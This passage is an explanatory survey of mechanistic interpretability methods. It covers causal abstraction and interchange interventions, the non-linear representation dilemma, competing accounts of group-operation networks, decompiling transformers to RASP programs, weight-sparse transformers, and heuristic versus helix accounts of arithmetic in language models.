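For example, in the shortcut circuit from earlier, D1 tracks `b1`, but the output copies only D2, which holds the final answer. The IIA was therefore only 50% when D1 alone stood for `b1`.

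Now let the alignment map use both parts together:

```
b1 = D1
b2 = (D1 == D2)
```

This map loses no information, because we can recover D2 as `b1 == b2`. To swap `b1`, we translate D1 and D2 into `b1` and `b2`, replace `b1`, and translate back. This last step recomputes D2 from the new `b1`, and the output copies D2. The circuit gives the program's answer after every swap, so its IIA rises to 100%.

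The circuit hasn't changed. The alignment map compares `b1` with `b2` when it translates the values back. Geiger and colleagues use the same pair of circuits to describe what such an intervention involves. To make `b1` true, we have to fix D1 at "true" and replace the function that computes D2 with `a3 == a4`. In effect, we rewire the shortcut circuit until it behaves like the program, and they ask whether we would still want to say the original circuit implements that program.

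A map limited to rotations can't do this. If the base and the source have the same D2 but different values of D1, the rotated swap changes D2 by a fixed amount, whether D2 started at 0 or 1. Under the program, the answer must flip in both cases, which would need a rise in one and a fall in the other.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (published in 2025) generalises this trick. It allows the alignment map to be any *bijection*, meaning any function that gives each pattern of activity in a layer its own code and can be reversed. The theorem states that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

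- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is *input-injective*, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every layer is *output-surjective*, so for each possible answer there is some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large and deep enough to have a place for each program variable in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
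- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that copy values from other inputs, including inputs on which the experimenter has already made a swap.

A small case makes the proof easier to follow. It uses the 16 binary inputs and a layer with two neurons, and we want to align the layer with one program variable.

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16, and let the alignment map translate the activations for input $n$ into the code $(n, n)$. Injectivity guarantees that no two inputs need the same code.
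2. Let the first number in the code stand for the program variable. It identifies the input, so we can work out the variable's value from it, whatever the variable is.
3. Swapping the variable replaces the first number and gives a code $(m, n)$. There are 240 such codes with $m \neq n$, and no ordinary input produces any of them, so we may still choose what they mean.
4. For each one, run the program on input $n$ with the variable's value from input $m$, and note its answer. Then pick an unused pattern of activations that makes the rest of the network give this answer, and let the code translate into that pattern.

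Output-surjectivity ensures that some activation pattern produces each answer. Because the network is continuous, small changes to that pattern lead to the same answer, so there are infinitely many patterns to choose from. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and extends the map to all other activation patterns.

Every swap now succeeds, but only because somebody ran the program in step 4 and stored 240 answers in the map. The later layers contribute only states that lead to each answer. We could use the same construction for any of the 15 equality programs.

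The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built equality network from the previous section, because that network isn't injective. Its first hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), since it keeps only the differences within each pair. But `a1 == a3` is true for the first input and false for the second, so no map can recover it from this layer. This rules out the program that compares the other pairs. The same argument rarely works for real networks. The paper proves that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective, if we ignore rounding. It also reports that in a small trained network, 1.28 million different inputs all produced different hidden states.

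The theorem doesn't undermine listings like Balogh's, which fix the alignment by naming neurons. N2123 is one particular number in GPT-2, so nobody can redefine it after a failed test. Such a listing may well be wrong, but it isn't trivial. The risk of triviality is greater when an author responds to a failed test by searching for a more complicated pattern that "really" stands for the exception.

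### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To find out whether gradient descent can learn one, the researchers compared a map that uses individual neurons, one that allows rotations, and a non-linear one. The non-linear map is itself a neural network, built so that it can run backwards.

The first experiment used the equality task, with a network of three layers and 16 neurons per layer. With rotations, the IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work on this task, but with the non-linear map it was close to perfect in every layer. So the drop shows that a rotation no longer recovers the variables, but not that the network has lost them. The non-linear map also reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

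The other main experiment used *indirect object identification*. In this task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the person who receives the object. The researchers tested this program:

```
abab = (the giver is the first person named)
if abab:
    return second_name
return first_name
```

They looked for `abab` in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

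The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers aligned it with the program almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Maps with one or two layers achieved perfect alignment only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to extract, which a single score from a powerful map would not have shown.

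The untrained model behind these scores gives the right answer only when we intervene. If we swap in values from the same input, nothing changes, and the model gives its usual useless answer. An IIA above the network's own accuracy is therefore a sign that the map has learned part of the task. The paper notes that even rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. The lower-bound program had an IIA of 0.90 in Alpaca, although Alpaca was right only 85% of the time. This gap needs an explanation, which could be that the two figures were measured on different mixes of easy and hard inputs.

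Low scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers tried to align the equality network with a program whose only intermediate value is a copy of the first object. The theorem suggests that a map exists, but no map they tried scored above about 50%. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, the non-linear map scored at most 55% even on its training data. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored above 99% on its training data, presumably by memorising them.

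The researchers think their map was too small to learn the required function. The network keeps the information about the first object but compresses it. In the third layer, the closest pair of hidden states with the same answer was about 270 times closer together than the closest pair with different answers, compared with a factor of two at the input.

The length of the search also matters. In the smallest untrained Pythia model, the map's loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. Someone who stopped at 5,000 steps would have concluded that the program didn't fit.

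### Which maps to allow

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. A reasonable argument for this is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily use a linearly encoded variable. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of tasks from arithmetic to sentiment, and know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map.

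Some small networks encode variables nonlinearly. For example, some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity and whose length encodes its position in the sequence. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along one line, and a linear map can't separate them. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss such a variable, but allowing any map would let them find whatever they look for. If we test only linear maps, we also can't use their success to show that networks encode variables linearly.

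Another option is to penalise complex maps. In the proof for a single variable, the map needed a table of 240 answers to support a three-line program, whereas a rotation of the same two neurons needs only one angle. Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations, because a large probe can learn the task itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and scoring the length of the probe's description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that none of these settled the question. Researchers still don't agree on how to weigh a simpler map against a higher IIA.

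Testing the map on new inputs has produced the clearest result so far. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Rotations also did reasonably well on the trained model. The main text describes the non-linear map's failure to generalise as if it applied to both models, but the appendix shows that it occurs only on the untrained one.

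This is good evidence that training produced something the map could use for new names. It doesn't show that the model runs the program with `abab`, because a rival program that also distinguishes the two sentence patterns could do just as well.

### Implementing a program and explaining with it

Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, since it holds even under the causal conditions that were supposed to answer those arguments. They accept the result. On their view, explaining something causally means being able to say what would happen under interventions, and a map like the one in the proof makes this possible for every variable in the program. They see no purely causal reason to reject such a map, so anyone who wants to exclude it as "unnatural" has to justify this in another way.

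However, they deny that every program a network implements helps to explain it. We have seen a small sample of the network's behaviour, and we almost always want to know what it will do on other inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined exactly.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether these two relations match. If the child follows the equality program, the same steps should work once arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, either the program was wrong or it applies only to faces. Similarly, a program for checking whether a price lies within a range should still work if the price is in Turkish lira. We can't get such predictions from the map in the proof, because it has no entry for an input until someone runs the program on it.

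This answer's weakness is that it makes explanation depend on the user's purpose. Two authors who care about different inputs could both be right to prefer different programs for the same network. This is tolerable for pseudocode as long as the author states the range of inputs. The answer also leaves the word "implements" with very little meaning, so an author who uses it should specify the kind of map.

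Prediction also helps with rivals that fit too well. Suppose a network follows the equality program except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as equal. A rival with an extra line for that pair has a higher IIA:

```
b1 = (a1 == a2) or (a1, a2) == (7, 9)
```

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the original program may still explain more. With it, we can say that the network answers wrongly because it misrepresents 7 and 9 as equal, whereas under the rival program the answer is not a mistake. If further training removes the error, the original program will have predicted the network's behaviour better. If the network makes the same kind of error on other pairs, we need a new program, because neither program describes that pattern.

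### How many explanations fit a small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this by training multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They followed the two usual strategies in interpretability. One is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. The other is to start from candidate algorithms and look for places in the network that align with them.

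Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. The explanations were therefore not *identifiable*, the statistical term for a quantity that ideal data would determine uniquely.

Ambiguity is more likely in small Boolean tasks because many formulas agree on a handful of inputs. For example, many of the 15 equality programs stop being equivalent if the inputs can take more than two values. For (1, 2, 1, 3), the original returns true because both of its pairs differ, while the program that pairs the first input with the third and the second with the fourth returns false. A larger range of inputs removes some rivals before any intervention, but it can't remove those that compute the same function in a different way. Most listings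 for language models cover tasks where nobody has tried to count such rivals.

### The dispute over group operations

A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements $a$ and $b$ and return $ab$, the result of doing $b$ and then $a$. Three teams then described how such networks compute $ab$.

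Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In outline, the program is:

```
AB = matrix(a) @ matrix(b)
for each candidate c:
    score[c] = trace(AB @ inverse(matrix(c)))
return the c with the highest score
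```

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They argued that the networks use *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the whole group. One such block contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to place 3. A program based on blocks of this kind could look like this:

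```
for every i, k and j:
    if b moves i to k and a moves k to j:
        raise the score of each c that moves i to j
return the c with the highest score
```

The two listings can agree on every score, even though they look very different. Suppose `matrix(a)` is the simplest choice, a 5 × 5 table with a 1 wherever $a$ moves the object in that column to the place in that row. The trace then counts the objects that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place. The coset program counts the same thing, and the steps in its loop are the individual multiplications in `matrix(a) @ matrix(b)`. Finding that a network's scores follow the trace formula therefore doesn't show which program it runs. This example shows that the two teams needed evidence about the hidden neurons. It doesn't show that they were describing the same algorithm, because the networks may use other matrices and other cosets.

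Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure in the hidden layer that both earlier accounts had missed, and offered a more complete description that partly unifies them. They tested this description by turning it into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs would establish the accuracy whether or not the description is right. A proof can cover many pairs at once by using the described structure, but it guarantees little if the weights don't have that structure.

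"Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations: A Case Study with Group Operations" turned its description of networks trained on the group S5 into a proof of their accuracy. Checking the proof was about three times as fast as running a network on every pair of inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from earlier descriptions alone.

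The proof is stronger evidence than a high correlation between the network's scores and a formula, because any part of the network that the description gets wrong weakens the guarantee. But the earlier accounts may have failed because they were incomplete rather than false. More than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee, perhaps because they use a different algorithm or use the same one less cleanly. Nobody has produced a comparable proof for pseudocode describing a large language model.

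### When two listings are the same program

Before testing a listing against a rival, we should check that they really differ. Rewriting the equality program with `!=` gives

```
d1 = (a1 != a2)
d2 = (a3 != a4)
return d1 == d2
```

In this program, `d1` is the negation of `b1`, and `d2` is the negation of `b2`. Any network that implements one program also implements the other, because we can swap the labels "true" and "false" in the alignment map. No experiment could distinguish the two programs, so they are not rivals.

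*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if they describe exactly the same models. By this definition, the original equality program and the one-at-a-time program are not equivalent, because the hand-built network implements only the original. Its first hidden layer is the same for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so it cannot encode `(a1 == a2) == a3`, which differs between those inputs.

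Their method can compare two networks without knowing which program either one runs. It changes parts of a network that don't matter for the task, which gives variants that should still run the same program. It then asks whether the network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, using a measure of how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

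$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was at least as close. If this is always the case, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If it happens half the time, the other network is indistinguishable from a variant, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers whose programs they had written themselves. Each program decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 variants of each, networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Programs can therefore be more or less alike on this measure, as they can to a person reading the code. Whether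 ascending and descending sorts count as one program or two depends on how much detail the author means to claim.

Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Those studies are open to the same doubts about identifiability as any others, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the test with known programs. There were exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, which they explain only tentatively.

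The method could test whether models trained from other random seeds run the same program as GPT-2 Small. A high score would support applying the listing to those models, but it wouldn't show that the listing describes GPT-2 Small correctly.

### Testing against the best rival

An author who has a program with a high IIA can test it against a rival in four steps:

1. **Name the best rival.** It should give the same outputs and share as many variables with the program as possible. Useful candidates are the same steps in another order, a smooth formula in place of an `if`, and a version in which the supposed condition is only a readout.
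2. **Find an intervention on which the two disagree.** If there is none, they are the same program as far as this kind of intervention can show, and the author should claim only what they have in common.
3. **Run it, and report those cases separately.** An average over all swaps hides the difference if the two programs agree on most of them.
4. **Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.** It should have the same architecture, and the search should use the same kind of map for the same number of steps.

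We can test the original equality program and its one-at-a-time rival on the hand-built network. Swaps of `a1 == a2` can't distinguish them, so we instead assume that each program's second variable corresponds to the neurons $h_3$ and $h_4$. This variable is `a3 == a4` in the original and `(a1 == a2) == a3` in the rival. By calculation, the two programs give different outputs after a swap of this variable for 128 of the 256 pairs of base and source.

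One of these pairs has (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source. After the swap, the original returns true and the rival returns false. In the network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are zero for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the answer stays true. The rival scores 50% over all 256 pairs but 0% on the 128 decisive ones, where the original scores 100%.

The best rival to Balogh's April listing is the common-cause account, in which the layer's input $x$ determines both the size of the output and the activation of N2123. The two predict different results from forcing N2123 on, and Balogh's null result favours the rival. If a later listing uses a property of $x$ as its condition, its best rival will be a formula in which the output grows smoothly with that property. Changing the property in small steps would distinguish the two.

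Testing the program on an untrained network helps show whether the alignment map has learned to compute the program itself, which a comparison with a rival can miss. If the map has learned it, the program can beat its rival by a wide margin, and will probably beat it in the untrained network too. The comparison between trained and untrained networks should use inputs that share no names, numbers or other specific content with those in the search. Trained and untrained Pythia models both scored 100% on familiar names, and differed only on new ones. It is best to use several random seeds, because the search can fail. In one of five trained Pythia models, the researchers found no alignment even with their complex maps, and they suspect that the map's training was at fault.

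## Running the program in place of the network

If a program runs, we can use it to replace the network or one of its layers. We let the program compute the output from the same input and measure the match accuracy, which is how often the two outputs agree. The inputs have to be new, because a program with enough lines could store the answers for the inputs its author used. The test is demanding because every line has to compute something, and anything the program leaves out will be missing from the output.

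### Why the GPT-2 listing can't run yet

Balogh's April listing could replace layer 11 of GPT-2 Small only if it returned the 768 numbers that the layer adds to each token's residual stream. "Shift the prediction toward function words" doesn't specify any of them, and about 3,040 of the layer's neurons have no description.

An author could fill the gaps with the network's own parts, so that the line for the Core group adds the vectors of five real neurons and the last line adds the vectors of the rest. The listing would then run and probably match GPT-2 on most tokens, but the match would come from the copied neurons.

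This version would still allow one useful test. According to the listing, the twenty handler neurons contribute only when the exception neuron fires. We could set the handlers to zero on tokens where it fires and, separately, on tokens where it doesn't, then compare the damage per token. If the branch is real, there should be almost no damage on the tokens where the exception neuron doesn't fire.

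Any score for a program that replaces a single layer needs a baseline. GPT-2 still predicts fairly well without layer 11, so an empty program may leave the top prediction unchanged on most tokens. Balogh's best linear map is a stronger baseline, since it amounts to a one-line program. Comparing the full set of probabilities would also be better than comparing only the top token.

### A programming language for transformers

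In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those a transformer can perform. A RASP program for a task shows one way a transformer could solve it, but a trained transformer may not solve it that way. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) recounts that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The patterns matched only partially for string reversal.

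Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction. They start from a trained transformer and recover a program from its weights. Their dialect, D-RASP, has four main operations:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions, as attention does.
- `aggregate` turns these scores into weights and takes a weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions.
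- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Each program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which record the token and the position number at each place in the input.

The translation works by multiplying out the network's formulas. In the first layer, each vector is the sum of a part $t$ for the token and a part $p$ for the position. If $M$ combines an attention head's weights, the score between positions $i$ and $s$ is

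$$(t_i + p_i)^\top M\,(t_s + p_s) = t_i^\top M t_s + t_i^\top M p_s + p_i^\top M t_s + p_i^\top M p_s$$

Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line with its own table of numbers. The rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions instead of neurons, so a person can read them. The same expansion works in later layers, with a separate variable for each path the information could have taken.

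Layer normalisation gets in the way, because its division by the spread $\sigma(x)$ makes every term depend on all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

They prove that if this replacement is exact, every transformer of the GPT-2 type has a D-RASP program with identical outputs. The versions of GPT-2 that other researchers fine-tuned to work without normalisation suggest that the assumption is plausible, but it has to be checked for each network.

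Like the decision tree for a ReLU network, this program exists whatever the network has learned, and it can be very long. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four attention heads and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers, because each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables.

### Cutting the program down

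Huang and colleagues then simplify the program in three steps:

1. They attach a trainable gate to each input of each operation. A closed gate replaces the input with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the network's. (To avoid writing out millions of lines, they begin by pruning whole groups of them.)
2. They try to replace each MLP function with one from a small library, such as "leave the input unchanged" or "keep only the largest entry".
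3. They do the same for the tables, with entries such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one position earlier". If nothing in the library fits, they train the table toward zeros and whole numbers.

For networks that find the most frequent letter in a string, the 56 lines and the 16 million lines both shrink to the same three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
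prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Without a `select` line, all positions get equal weight, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the string so far. The second line uses these shares as scores, so the program outputs the letter with the largest share.

A decompilation counts as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold the researchers say they chose by common sense. How strict this is depends on the task. If the answer is a sequence, it counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every position that counted in training. To match on 90% of 50-token answers, the program has to agree on about 99.8% of individual tokens, if errors are independent. But if the answer is a single bit, a program that always returns 1 may match on half of the inputs.

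### Two extracted programs

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Its program, slightly simplified, is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)            # the previous token
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)            # the token to output next
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=bias)               # favours the end marker
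prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23. The program's first two lines store, at each position, the token just before it. The next two lines look for an earlier position where the stored token is 23. That position holds the 6 in the original list, so the program outputs 6. When the list runs out, the bias gives the end marker the highest score.

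This is the mechanism of an *induction head*, which researchers had already found in language models. Here the lines are in the same order as the computation, since `a1` comes from the first layer and `a2` from the second.

The program's reported match accuracy is 94%, and its task accuracy rounds to 100%. The network is right on more than 99% of inputs at every length tested. These figures can't all describe the same sample, because a program and a network that are both right this often would agree on at least 98% of inputs.

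The other program contains a condition. Its network reads strings of opening brackets `a` and closing brackets `b`, nested at most four deep, and has to say which symbols may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

Attention takes averages, so `a1` contains the shares of `a` and `b` and not their counts. The network can still check the depth, because the start marker occurs exactly once and its share is therefore $1/n$ in a string of $n$ symbols. Huang and colleagues infer that the MLP function allows another `a` if

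$$\frac{\#a}{n} - \frac{\#b}{n} < 4 \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

It allows `b` if there are more `a`s than `b`s, and the end of the string if the counts are equal. Attention computes the shares of `a`s and `b`s, and the MLP layer in the same block uses them, so the condition can affect what it controls. Ordinary training can evidently produce a working `if`, at least in a small network with a single task.

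However, the researchers worked out these three rules by looking at the MLP's responses to sample inputs. The program that scored 99% still contains the MLP function, because nothing in the library could replace it. To test the rules, one would have to write them into the second line and run the program again. Much of the paper has the same limitation. Library entries replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP functions in the printed programs, so people still have to interpret the remaining tables and functions.

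Making a program more readable can make it less accurate. In two of the printed programs, substituting library entries lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%, both below the paper's threshold.

### Which networks decompile

All the networks trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues say that a network *length-generalises* if it is still at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers do this when a short RASP program for the task exists. These totals come from counting the rows of the paper's results tables:

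| Networks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, length-generalising | 13 | 13 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not length-generalising | 18 | 0 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not length-generalising | 3 | 0 |

The pattern is striking, though ten of the 18 failures are unfinished versions of just two networks, saved during training. The researchers also trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight tasks, and here the match between the two properties is looser:

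| Task | Length-generalising, of 10 | Decompiled, of 10 | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Binary majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three networks decompiled without length-generalising, and at least three others did the reverse. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, ten networks used seven different sets of components, but all ten decompiled to the same program. A program listing can therefore hold for many networks even if the neuron or head numbers differ between them.

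### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers rather than a weakness of the method. In their view, a network that doesn't generalise probably relies on heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They accept that the method can miss an existing program, for example if normalisation does something that a constant can't replace.

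Among the formal languages, the method worked for bracket strings of depth 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, although the depth-3 network was 100% accurate at every length. A program for depth 3 exists, since changing the 4 in the inequality above to a 3 gives one. We can't tell from the failure whether the network uses normalisation to follow this program or computes the answer in another way.

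The range of inputs also affects whether a network can be decompiled. The program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and on long inputs a network that doesn't generalise gives erratic answers that no short program could reproduce. The researchers repeated the procedure using only short inputs on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of them now decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once a constant had replaced the normalisation. Half of these failures therefore came from the long inputs rather than from how the network solves the task it learned.

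A successful search is therefore more informative than a failed one. A short program that matches the network on new inputs is direct evidence that such a program exists, while a failed search rules out only programs that this language can express, that this search could reach, and that cover all of the chosen inputs.

### Networks designed to be programs

Some researchers avoid the search by designing the network around a program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two such projects from 2023. David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Dan Friedman and colleagues trained *Transformer Programs*, which are transformers constrained so that they can be converted into readable code throughout training.

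Tracr is useful for testing interpretability methods because we know in advance which program the weights implement. But a method that recovers programs from compiled weights may not work on weights learned through ordinary training. With a Transformer Program, the listing describes the network exactly, although it isn't evidence about networks trained without the same constraints.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a milder constraint. Training forces most weights to be zero, so each component has few connections. The researchers then pruned the network separately for each of several simple tasks to find the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with a similar loss on its training text. To check each circuit, the researchers removed its few nodes and kept the rest of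 the network. This severely impaired performance on the task.

The two tests together show that the circuit is sufficient for the task and that the network needs it, but they don't show what each node does. Each circuit also describes the network's behaviour on only one narrow task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It therefore looks for explanations of single weights, and finds them for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

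An account of a sparse network doesn't automatically apply to the dense models that people use. OpenAI's researchers try to connect the two with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between a sparse network and an existing dense one. They train the sparse network and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This substitutes a readable layer for an unreadable one, but good predictions from the mixture would only show that the sparse layer produces similar results, and it might do so by a different mechanism.

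### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Some behaviours may have no single short algorithm to find. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They found that, for each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B's layers produce the answer.

Most of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, for example. The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. In pseudocode, their account is roughly:

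```
for each heuristic neuron:
    if the two numbers fit its pattern:
        raise the scores of certain answers slightly
return the answer with the highest score
```

The `if` here is accurate in the limited sense that applies to single neurons in an MLP layer. The order of the loop doesn't matter within a layer.

The account's specific predictions about ablation were correct on average. When the researchers zeroed all neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fit the type fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. They also chose neurons to zero using only the numbers in each prompt. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of heuristic neurons that didn't apply to the prompt.

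The circuit's headline score, a *faithfulness* of 0.96, is easier to reach than a match accuracy of 96%. It measures how close the correct answer's score comes to the highest score when average values replace everything outside the circuit. If the correct answer scored 19 and a wrong one 20, the ratio would be 0.95, even though the circuit would have chosen the wrong answer. The researchers also used only prompts that the full model gets right, so the score doesn't reflect whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model.

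The account is weakest at explaining the model's mistakes. If wrong answers came from too few applicable heuristics, the prompts the model got wrong should have fewer associated neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on these prompts.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more unified explanation. It proposes that models represent a number $n$ as a point on a helix, which combines a part that grows with $n$ and parts that go around in circles:

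$$n, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

Each of several periods $T$ has its own circle. With a period of 10, for instance, the position on the circle gives the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, as on a clock face, so the researchers call this the Clock algorithm. They conclude that in one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a + b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

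Their main evidence is that a helix for $a + b$ with nine parameters describes the model's state at some layers better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions. This is good evidence about how the model stores the sum but weaker evidence about how it computes the sum, because a collection of heuristics could also produce a result in this form.

The two accounts may therefore be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers is reading a circle with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the part that grows with $n$. Nikankin and colleagues similarly consider the periodic features found in earlier work to be part of a larger mechanism. If the accounts are compatible, `answer = a + b` on a helix would fairly summarise what passes between the layers, and the bag of heuristics would describe the computation inside them.

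Running the Clock algorithm and the heuristics as programs would help show which better describes the model. An exact implementation of the Clock algorithm always adds correctly, so it matches the model only where the model is right. A program built from the heuristics could make mistakes, and if it made the same mistakes as the model, that would be strong evidence for the heuristics.

### What a proof adds to a sample

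Match accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If a program agrees with a network on all of 3,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such inputs. But they could still disagree on more than 16,000 of the roughly 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and those lists might all be of one kind, such as lists with two nearly equal numbers.

A *compact proof*, such as the one for networks trained on the group S5, gives a guarantee covering every input in a specified set. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a bound too low to be useful.

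*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Understanding the network better led to proofs that needed less computation, and the tightness of the performance bound measured the quality of the explanation.

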